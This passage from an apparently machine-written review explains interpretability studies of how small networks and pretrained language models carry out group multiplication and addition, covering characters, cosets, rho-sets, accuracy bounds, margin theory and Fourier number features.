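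Permutations can also be represented by matrices. With three items, let B reverse the list (x, y, z) and let A swap its first two entries. Applying B and then A gives (z, y, x) and then (y, z, x). Applying A first gives (y, x, z) and then (z, x, y), so the order matters, as it does for matrix multiplication. None of these 3 by 3 matrices changes a list with three equal entries, so that direction is redundant. Removing it leaves two dimensions, in which the three items are the corners of an equilateral triangle and the six permutations are its rotations and reflections. This smaller representation is irreducible, meaning it has no smaller representation inside it.

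The permutations of five items form the group S₅, which has 120 elements and seven irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to everything. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made by an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation, the analogue of the triangle, has four dimensions, and the others have four, five, five and six. A representation with d dimensions has d² entries, so the seven together have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. These entries form a complete set of building blocks for lists of 120 values, as the 113 waves did for the numbers modulo 113. A list is Fourier-sparse when it can be built from the entries of only a few representations.

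The blocks have unequal sizes, so the noise baseline differs between them. With the constant removed, a random list has on average 0.8% of its variance in the sign representation, 13% in the standard one and 30% in the six-dimensional one. A share of 30% would therefore be well above chance for the standard representation but typical of noise for the six-dimensional one.

### An algorithm for any group

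Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve any group operation with the following steps.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix of the inverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. The total, called the character, is the logit for c.

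If c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible character. For rotations, the character is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is the special case for modular addition. In the standard representation of S₅, the character is the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4. The highest-scoring wrong answers differ from it by one swap, so they agree with it on three items and score 2.

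Chughtai and colleagues tested the proposal on a network without attention, which has a separate embedding for each input, one layer of 128 neurons and an output matrix. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations in S₅. Their analysis closely follows the 2023 study of modular addition.

The logits correlated with the characters of only two representations, the standard (0.77) and the sign (0.51). Together these characters explained 84.8% of the logits' variance, and replacing the logits with them reduced the loss by 70%. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of the same two representations, with 93.0% of the variance in the standard and 6.95% in the sign, far above the noise baselines of 13% and 0.8% respectively.

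The neurons divided cleanly into 119 for the standard representation, seven for the sign representation and two that never fired. In the 119 standard neurons, the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 77% of the variance and the entries of ρ(ab) only 11%, the same share as the a + b terms explained in neuron 0 of the modular addition network. The network still relied on the ρ(ab) entries. Deleting them raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, compared with 4.8 for random guessing, while deleting the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss. Suitable combinations of neuron activations reproduced the whole matrix ρ(ab) with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

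"A Toy Model of Universality" (2023) repeated the main measurements on seven groups, with four networks for each group and architecture. The embeddings were always sparse in a few representations, and removing the predicted logit terms always severely damaged performance. Keeping only those terms lowered the average loss for all three permutation groups, S₅, S₆ and the even permutations of five items. But for addition modulo 113 and 118, it raised the average loss by a factor of more than 400, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.9 × 10⁻³ in the attention-free networks at 113. Each average covers four runs, so one bad run could be responsible, but the claim that the predicted terms account for all of the performance is weaker for those groups.

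Networks learned different representations depending on the random seed. In 50 runs on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer low-dimensional representations and could not explain why the standard representation was much more common than the other four-dimensional one. For the multiplication in step 2, they showed that ρ(ab) is present after the neurons, but not how the neurons compute it.

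### Neurons that sort permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. They examined each neuron's input before the nonlinearity, which is the sum of one number that depends on a and one that depends on b. A histogram over the 120 permutations of S₅ showed that these numbers took only a handful of distinct values.

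The values correspond to cosets. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. Combining every element of the subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset, and the cosets divide the group into equal-sized blocks. Modulo 7, the squares 1, 2 and 4 form a subgroup under multiplication, and its other coset is 3, 5 and 6. In S₅, the permutations that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup of 24, and its cosets are the five sets of permutations that send item 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

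One of their examples shows how a neuron uses such sets. Let ab mean "first b, then a", and suppose the neuron tests whether ab sends item 5 to place 1. The contribution of b to the neuron's input depends only on the place m′ to which b sends item 5, and the contribution of a depends only on the place m whose content a moves to place 1. The neuron receives v(m) − v(m′), where v has the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5. This input is zero exactly when m = m′, which means that ab sends item 5 to place 1.

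The neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, so it fires in 10 of the 25 equally likely combinations of m and m′, and the product is never in the set when it fires. Its output weights then lower the scores of the answers that send item 5 to place 1. A zero output doesn't establish that the product is in the set, because this is true for only 5 of the 15 combinations that produce a zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires for the other ten, so both neurons output zero only when the product is in the set. There are 25 such sets, one for each item and place, and together they identify every permutation.

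Stander and colleagues measured how well this description fits by adding up a neuron's variance within each coset and dividing by its total variance. A value of 0 means the neuron is constant on every coset. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ (in 128 networks) or all 1,455 subgroups of S₆ (in 100 networks). For random values on S₅, the best subgroup would give about 2. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority were below 10⁻⁶, so choosing the best of many subgroups cannot explain the result. Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

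### Evidence that both accounts predict

A network that counts how many of the 25 sets contain both ab and c is counting the items that the two permutations send to the same place, which is the standard character plus 1. The logits therefore correlate with the character under the coset account as well as when the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

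Recovering ρ(ab) from the neurons is no more decisive. The 25 yes-or-no answers to "does ab send item i to place j?" are the entries of the 5 by 5 permutation matrix of ab, and each entry of the standard representation is a linear combination of them. A researcher could therefore reconstruct ρ(ab) very accurately from neurons that detect the sets, and deleting ρ(ab) would also destroy the information about the sets. Stander and colleagues report finding no lookup table of matrices, and no matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

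| Observation | Multiplying matrices | Sorting into cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow characters | Predicted | Predicted |
| Each neuron has one representation | Predicted | Only partly explained |
| ρ(ab) can be read from the neurons | Predicted | Predicted |
| Deleting ρ(ab) ruins the network | Predicted | Predicted |
| Neuron inputs are constant on cosets | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights | Not predicted | Predicted |

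The last row refers to a correlation of 0.81 between the output weights of neurons for the same coset. The correlation was nearly zero for neurons whose subgroups are only of the same type, although such neurons often share a representation.

A function that is constant on cosets usually contains several representations. For the subgroup of permutations that keep the first three items among themselves, for example, 44% of the variance is in the standard representation and 56% is in a five-dimensional one. Stander and colleagues observed that each trained neuron contains only one representation, which the coset account does not explain. They conjectured that training favours giving the right answer a larger lead over the others, but had no other explanation.

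### Interventions that did not separate them

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account by altering their networks. According to the account, swapping the two embeddings should ruin the network, because they sort permutations by different criteria. Reversing the sign of one embedding should prevent the cancellation, but reversing both should not. Replacing the activation function with the absolute value should help, since one neuron could then do the work of two. All these predictions held, and Stander and colleagues pointed out that the matrix account doesn't predict the last one.

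In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups and therefore no useful exact cosets, although later researchers have proposed approximate cosets.

| Intervention | Loss, S₅ | Loss, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
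| Swap the two embeddings | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Use the absolute value | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 0.0021 | 0.78 |

The losses differ in size because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps, but every intervention has the same kind of effect in both columns. The absolute value helps in both tasks because only the |x|/2 part of a neuron's response is useful, so the change roughly doubles the useful signal. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but their results also fit an algorithm without cosets. The evidence for cosets over plain matrix multiplication is that the neurons' inputs are constant on cosets and the output weights are similar.

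### A shared set of vectors

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier accounts correctly describe single neurons but not how the neurons work together. Their explanation starts from what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute among themselves. For example, the corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for the permutations of three items. The standard representation of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each item.

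Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors from the set, b and b′. Its inputs and output weights are

input: b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′, output weight for answer z: −b·ρ(z)b′,

where x and y are the two permutations and a is a fixed vector. In the example of the five items, the products of a with the five vectors are the table v, and the neuron for b and b′ lowers the score of every answer that sends item b′ to place b. The formula adds two requirements to the coset account. The network must have a neuron for every one of the 25 pairs, and they must all use the same table.

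Under these requirements, the total score of z, apart from a constant and an overall scale, is minus the sum of max(0, v(π(j)) − v(j)) over the five items j, where π is the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹. For the right answer, π leaves every item in place and the sum is zero. For any wrong answer, π moves at least one item to a place with a higher value, so the score is negative. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, the right answer leads by at least 2. This lead is the same for all 14,400 input pairs because the score depends on x, y and z only through π, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance. If each neuron had a different table, the neurons would still be constant on cosets, but the lead could vary between pairs and even disappear.

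They prove that a neuron's input function has this form exactly when it is both constant on cosets and built from a single representation. Each earlier finding therefore gives one of the two conditions, and neither condition implies the other. For example, the character belongs to one representation but isn't constant on cosets.

The size of the smallest ρ-set also explains much about which representations networks learn, because a complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors in the set.

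| Representation of S₅ | Dimensions | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

One of the two four-dimensional representations needs four times as many neurons as the other, which explains the preference that had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in their 50 runs, needs three times as many neurons as the layer contains. Neuron count doesn't explain everything, because the first five-dimensional representation appeared about as often as the two that need 100 neurons, although its full circuit needs only 36.

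### Accuracy bounds as a test of an explanation

Since the interventions couldn't rank the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a test from earlier work on a simpler task, which measures how much of a network's accuracy can be proved from each explanation. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only produce a low number.

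The program works in four steps.

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong one in the idealized network.
3. Use the weights to compute an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones, for each input pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

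Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation. The purpose of the check is to test the explanation, which should allow a check with fewer operations if it captures the network's structure. With N group elements and m neurons, the full check takes on the order of mN³ operations, and the program takes on the order of mN². Step 2 needs fewer operations because the leads are equal, so a single input pair can stand for all of them.

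Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and computed three bounds for each.

| Method | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set explanation, the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The mean of 50.4% combines two very different groups. The ρ-set explanation proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and practically nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the table v varied between neurons, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. All 100 networks had neurons that were constant on cosets and limited to one representation,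 so both earlier descriptions fitted even the networks that the proofs showed to be unexplained.

The zero for the coset explanation is harder to interpret, because that explanation doesn't specify the table v, the sizes of the output weights or the constant added to each logit. The program therefore had to use worst-case assumptions for all of them. The lead in its idealized networks was positive, but much smaller than the limit on their difference from the real logits. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero may result from either a wrong explanation or a loose proof.

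The time saved is also smaller than it appears in the table, because the 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding the explanation for each network. That step includes clustering the neurons' vectors, which Wu and colleagues did several times per network, keeping the version that gave the best bound. This is legitimate because every bound is valid, but it takes more time. They could not prove a useful limit on the loss for any network, so the proofs cover whether the answers are right but not how confident the network is.

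The explanation fit a smaller share of the networks trained on other groups. It failed for 48% of those trained on the permutations of four items and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five items. Most of the networks it failed to fit lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs with fewer neurons, much as the neurons in a modular addition network approximate an integral, but they did not test this.

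## 2023 to 2026: Why training on modular addition produces single-frequency neurons

In most of the trained networks described so far, a typical neuron works at a single frequency, or in a single representation of the group. Stander and colleagues couldn't derive this from their coset account and conjectured that training favours a larger lead for the right answer. Theorists have proved results of this kind for simplified networks. These results affect how much periodicity counts as evidence, because a pattern that training produces under almost any successful algorithm can't help distinguish between them.

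### Weights from a formula

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights with which a network adds modulo p without training. The network has one layer of neurons and no attention, and each neuron squares its input. A neuron with frequency k has input weights cos(w_k a + φ₁) for the first number, a, and cos(w_k b + φ₂) for the second, b, and output weight cos(w_k c + φ₃) for answer c. The phases are random except that φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

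Writing w for w_k, the squared input is

Squaring cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂) gives 1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½ cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Multiplying this by the output weight gives nine waves, since the product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum.

| Wave in | Size | Phase under the rule |
|---|---|---|
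| a + b − c | ½ | 0 |
| a + b + c | ½ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| a − b − c | ½ | −2φ₂ |
| a − b + c | ½ | 2φ₁ |
| 2a − c | ¼ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2b − c | ¼ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2a + c | ¼ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2b + c | ¼ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| c alone | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

Only the wave in a + b − c helps find the answer, and it has a ninth of the power in one neuron's contribution. But it is the only wave with the same phase in every neuron, so it grows as neurons are added, while the others can cancel out.

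Six neurons are enough to cancel the unwanted waves exactly if their φ₁ values are 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300° and φ₂ = 4φ₁. The waves with phase 2φ₁ cancel because that phase takes the values 0°, 120° and 240° twice each, and cosines at three evenly spaced angles add up to zero for any a, b and c. The phase φ₁ − φ₂ alternates between 0° and 180°, so those waves cancel in pairs. The other unwanted waves also have evenly spaced phases and cancel, so the six neurons produce exactly 3 cos(w(a + b − c)).

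With random phases the cancellation is only approximate, and it improves with the number of neurons. Swaroop (2026) measured the resulting accuracy for p = 97 in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. Gromov's formula gives 95.6% with 64 squaring neurons and 99.97% with 128. With ReLU neurons, accuracy is 74.8% with 128 and 97.9% with 256.

The phases also determine the logits. If the network uses the same weights for both inputs, φ₁ equals φ₂ in every neuron and the waves in 2a − c and 2b − c no longer cancel. The three remaining waves combine into cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Pizza logit with its factor squared. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, the network produces the Clock logit instead, although each neuron has the same power spectrum in both networks.

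Gromov also trained such networks on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent and no penalty on the weights. They grokked, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered sharply around zero. The clustering was tighter with AdamW, a more elaborate training method.

### The largest margin

The formula proves that single-frequency neurons can do the task, but a network could do it differently. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues give an example of a squaring network that fits every pair with weights that aren't Fourier-sparse. They argue that training avoids such solutions because they have a smaller margin, which is the correct logit's lead over the highest wrong one on the pair where that lead is smallest. Larger weights produce larger leads, so margins must be compared with the total size of the weights held fixed.

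Morwani and colleagues prove that in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron has Gromov's form, with one frequency, equally tall waves and matched phases. They also prove that every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has at least one neuron. The theorem requires:

- one layer of squaring neurons, with separate weights for the two inputs and no constant terms
- at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113
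- training on all p² pairs
- a particular measure of total weight size, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

Neurons end up with a single frequency because that gives the largest lead for a given weight size. Averaged over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's lead is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the weights for a, b and c. If a neuron puts all its power into one frequency, the sum is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its power equally between two, each strength falls to 0.71, each product to 0.35, and the sum to 0.71. An equal split over n frequencies gives at most 1/√n, so a neuron with a flat spectrum over 56 frequencies gets at most 13% of the single-frequency lead. Each product is also multiplied by the cosine of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃, which is largest when φ₁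 + φ₂ = φ₃, and this explains the phase rule.

The link to training comes from an earlier theorem that the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find that network, but in experiments, networks with squaring neurons trained with the matching penalty approached the predicted margin, and almost exactly 100% of each neuron's power lay in one frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the share was only about 90%.

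That shortfall may come from the shape of the weights rather than from a second frequency in the algorithm. Swaroop found that the input weights of ReLU networks look more like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than cosines. A pure square wave has about 81% of its power at its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of it. So even a neuron that follows the theory's phase rule can fall well short of 100%.

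The prediction that every frequency appears fails for the 2023 transformer, which uses five of 56. That network is far from meeting the theorem's conditions, and the measure of weight size alone could make a difference. With squaring neurons, the output grows as the cube of the weights. Under the cubed measure, two neurons that each supply half of an output have the same total weight size as one neuron that supplies all of it. Under a squared measure, the pair's total is 26% larger, so a penalty on squared weights would favour fewer, larger neurons. The theorem explains why each neuron is sparse, but not why a whole network would use only five frequencies.

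Morwani and colleagues similarly prove that, for the permutations of five items, each neuron has one representation and all six nontrivial representations appear. The result requires at least 1,190 neurons, so it doesn't apply to the 128-neuron networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

### Frequencies that arrive one at a time

The margin concerns the end of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how two-layer networks with very small initial weights reach that point. It approximates training as two repeated steps.

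1. Neurons with tiny weights hardly affect the output, so each turns independently towards the direction that best matches the network's current error. One of them eventually grows large enough to matter.
2. The large neurons jointly reduce the loss as far as they can. What remains of the error becomes the target for the next round.

The loss therefore falls like a staircase, with a new feature at each drop.

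One analysis of modular addition represents the number a by a fixed list x shifted a places, and the network has to output x shifted a + b places. The analysis proves that the best direction for a small neuron consists of waves at the strongest frequency in x, with matched phases, and that there is no other local maximum. It also proves that six or more neurons at this frequency can reduce the loss as far as the frequency allows. The same problem then applies to the next neuron, with that frequency removed. The lower limit on the waiting time before a frequency is learned is inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes the limit eight times longer.

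They tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons and a list containing frequencies 1, 3 and 5 at strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies in that order, and the timing was close to that of the simulated approximation.

The proofs concern the approximation and assume that a whole group of neurons becomes large at once. The approximation has been proved to converge to real training only for a simpler linear network. The predicted order also depends on the frequencies in x having different magnitudes. In the usual setup, x is 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, so all its frequencies have the same magnitude and tie in the predicted order.

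### Competition inside a neuron

With tied frequencies, the random starting weights decide. He and colleagues analyze this case for a network that uses the same weights for both inputs, so that the phase rule says the output phase is twice the input phase. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the misalignment, meaning twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all weights are small, these change at approximately the following rates:

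- α grows at 2p αβ cos D
- β grows at p α² cos D
- D changes at −p (4β − α²/β) sin D.

A well-aligned frequency grows quickly, and growth speeds up alignment. If α and β start out equal, sin D falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time β has doubled. Frequencies in the same neuron don't interfere with each other at this stage. One comes to dominate because a small advantage in size or alignment compounds.

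*Probability-Signature Dynamics* attributes this independence to the task. Raising a by 1 moves the correct answer up one place, so the averages that drive the early gradients act on the weights as shifts. Because shifting a wave changes only its phase, waves at different frequencies develop separately.

He and colleagues prove that the phases align, and that if all frequencies start at equal size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. Both proofs assume squaring neurons, very small starting weights and training on all pairs. They also prove that squaring neurons together compute the right answer if every frequency has the same number of neurons, the waves are equally large, and the phases follow the alignment rule and balance around the circle. The logits then peak at a + b, with false peaks half as tall at 2a and 2b.

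The evidence that training produces such a balanced network is mostly experimental. In a ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23, every neuron settled on one frequency, with an output phase twice its input phase. The phases spread evenly around the circle, and all 11 frequencies appeared. He and colleagues have proved the even spread of phases only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. When ReLU neurons started with one frequency, a little power leaked into three and five times that frequency in the input weights, multiples that also appear in a square wave. The leak stays small because the update to the component at r times the main frequency shrinks roughly as 1/r², as He and colleagues prove for large p.

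In the follow-up *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, a squaring neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation. Its coefficient matrix also reduces to a single column times a single row. The neurons that Wu and colleagues described in permutation networks have this form, because b·ρ(x)a uses only two vectors. For groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, a neuron is equally likely to end up with any nontrivial representation, which is consistent with networks trained from different seeds having different key frequencies.

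Memana gives a counterexample to the claim that training always produces single-frequency neurons. A single ReLU neuron trains on the full table without weight decay and starts with a positive input for only one pair, (0, 0). If its output weight for the right answer is lower than the others, training reduces the neuron's input to zero, after which the neuron never changes. Its weights are one value at 0 and another everywhere else, like the lookup list in the five-number example, so each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies has an equal share of the power. An appendix gives a second case, in which the neuron stays active and memorizes one entry. Both outcomes have a probability above zero, although a random start in which only one of 12,769 pairs activates the neuron must be extremely rare. The counterexample is also weak evidence about large networks, in which a few dead neurons do no harm.

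### What the theory does to the evidence

Under this theory, each neuron in a small network trained on modular addition should have close to one frequency whether the network's logits follow the Clock formula or the Pizza formula. Observing such neurons therefore barely changes the odds between the two formulas. In the squaring network, for example, changing only the relation between φ₁ and φ₂ turns one kind of logit into the other.

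Phases are more informative than power spectra. He et al. built networks of 128 squaring neurons directly from the formula for p = 23, with waves of equal amplitude in every neuron. A network that used all 11 frequencies, with phases spread around the full circle, had a loss of 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. With the same frequencies but input phases confined to a 72° arc, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from uniform guessing. The neurons' power spectra are the same in both networks.

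The loss also depends on the number of frequencies. With phases around the full circle and 128 neurons in each case, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two and 0.029 with four. The number of key frequencies therefore indicates how the network separates the right answer from its near-ties, which the frequency of any single neuron does not.

The number of neurons that take part in the computation depends partly on the training method. Sager and colleagues compared standard training with a version that gives every first-layer neuron an equally large learning signal. Judged by the size of their outgoing weights, about 154 of 256 neurons took part under standard training and 254 under the modified version. Both networks computed with the same kind of waves, and their test accuracies were 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The larger circuit tolerated the deletion of neurons better,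 while the smaller one adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. The neuron count is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm, though it gives some indication of how the network will behave when neurons are deleted or it is retrained.

Single-frequency neurons are still evidence against memorization, because a neuron that stores one table entry has a flat spectrum regardless of why training produces single frequencies. Explaining why training produces them also strengthens the Fourier account, because the theory made other predictions that could have failed. Single frequencies were already known when Morwani and colleagues published their theorem, but the exact value of the largest margin was not, and their trained networks approached it. Kunin and colleagues derived the order in which frequencies appear, and their experiment matched it.

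The contrast is less sharp for whole networks, which can memorize and develop waves at the same time. He et al. found that single-frequency patterns, still mixed with noise, had begun to emerge by the end of memorization, when their network failed on all truly unseen pairs. Swaroop trained ReLU networks modulo 97 with 30% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. These networks never generalized, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Yet the neurons with a clearly dominant frequency still followed the phase rule almost exactly. When Swaroop read one frequency and three phases from each neuron and replaced its weights with clean waves, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The weights already contained the waves needed for addition, even though the network's own answers to unseen pairs were almost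 all wrong.

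## 2024 to 2025: Periodic number features in pretrained language models

Most of the networks described so far trained on a single operation, and researchers could choose between a few known algorithms for it. A language model trains on text and learns addition along the way, by a method that nobody specified. It also learns ordinary addition, in which 90 + 80 is 170 and doesn't wrap round to a remainder, so there is no obvious reason for it to place numbers on circles.

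A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and stores one vector for each token in its embedding table. GPT-2-XL has a separate token for every number up to 520, and the Llama 3 models have one for every number up to 999. Researchers can therefore take the Fourier transform of the number vectors, as they did for the numbers modulo 113. They usually report periods instead of frequencies, so a wave with 52 cycles over 520 numbers is described as having a period of 10.

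A list whose values depend only on the last digit of n repeats every ten steps, so all its power apart from the constant lies at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Any sum of waves at those periods also depends only on the last digit. Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 therefore show that the vectors carry information about the last digit. They don't show whether the ten digits lie on a circle or have unrelated vectors, because ten arbitrary vectors would also have their power at those five periods.

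### Filtering frequencies in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

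Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to an intermediate signal, to see what each layer contributes. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 favours numbers that agree with 108 modulo 5 and 10. They call this kind of contribution classification. Most MLPs also raise the logits of numbers close to 108, which they call approximation. Across the test questions, attention and MLP layers both had spikes at short periods, but only the MLPs had strong waves at long ones.

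They then filtered the layers' outputs, changing each output as little as possible while removing a chosen band of frequencies from the logits it produces. They set the cutoff at 50 cycles over the 520 numbers, so the high band contains period 10 and all shorter periods. The table gives the accuracy after filtering.

| Layers filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
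| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly computes its remainders. The evidence for the MLPs' role is good. Attention's role is less exclusive, because the MLPs can evidently do much of the remainder computation themselves. The model still answers 78% of questions correctly when only attention loses its high frequencies, but only 27% when the MLPs lose theirs too.

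Without high frequencies in attention, the model's answers were off by less than 6. Almost any model would make such errors after this filter, since waves with periods longer than ten barely differ between neighbouring numbers. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. This second result depends on the Fourier-sparse structure, because a peak built equally from all the short periods would still have been highest at the right answer.

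The filters show how the model writes its answer, but not how it combines the two inputs. Models can also learn addition without waves. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on only these questions developed no spikes and still reached 94.4% accuracy, with every error within 2 of the right answer. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen number vectors from the pretrained model. Pretraining clearly helps with addition, but the experiment swapped the whole embedding, so it doesn't show that the waves alone caused the gain.

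For models used without further training, the evidence was partly behavioural. When GPT-J, an open model from 2021, gave a wrong answer, it was off by a multiple of ten 93% of the time, and GPT-4's wrong answers always were. Any method that handles the last digit separately from the rest would tend to make such errors, whether or not it used periodic features.

### Reading digits from circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) started from the same kind of error. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit of the answer, often not the last one, whereas a model that stored numbers as slightly noisy quantities would mostly give answers close to the correct one.

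They trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and on Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. Each probe reads one digit d of a number by mapping the model's internal representation of the number to two coordinates, which should fall on a circle at the angle 2πd/10. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, the same procedure succeeded at most about 20% of the time. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, succeeded less than 1% of the time.

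These digit circles are very close to plain waves. The cosine for the tens digit changes in steps, taking one value for 40 to 49 and another for 50 to 59, but 97% of its power is at period 100. A probe for the tens digit and a probe for a wave of period 100 would therefore read almost the same signal.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts of the form "x + 0 =" and reversed the signal along a probe's two directions in layer 3. This should add 5 to one digit modulo 10, turning 375 into 325, for example. The model printed exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with under 1% for a similar intervention based on a straight line. About half of the outputs differed from the intended number by less than one unit in the altered digit's place.

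The low rate of exact hits isn't strong evidence against periodic features. Adding 5 always changes whether a number is even or odd, but reversing the period-10 circle leaves a separate wave at period 2 unchanged. A model with both waves would therefore receive contradictory information about the last digit. The same problem arises for the tens digit if the model has a wave at period 20. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have secondary representations, or that some information moves on before layer 3.

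### A helix with four periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined these observations into a single formula and tried to trace the whole computation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

They began with the signal in GPT-J after its first layer, for the numbers 0 to 360. Its spectrum had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The spike at period 2 was prominent with 360 numbers but disappeared when they included 361. (An odd count of numbers has no Fourier component with a period of exactly 2.) The signal also has a direction along which the numbers 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line, with a jump at 100. A circle combined with a straight line is a helix, so they modelled the signal for the number a as

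h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100],

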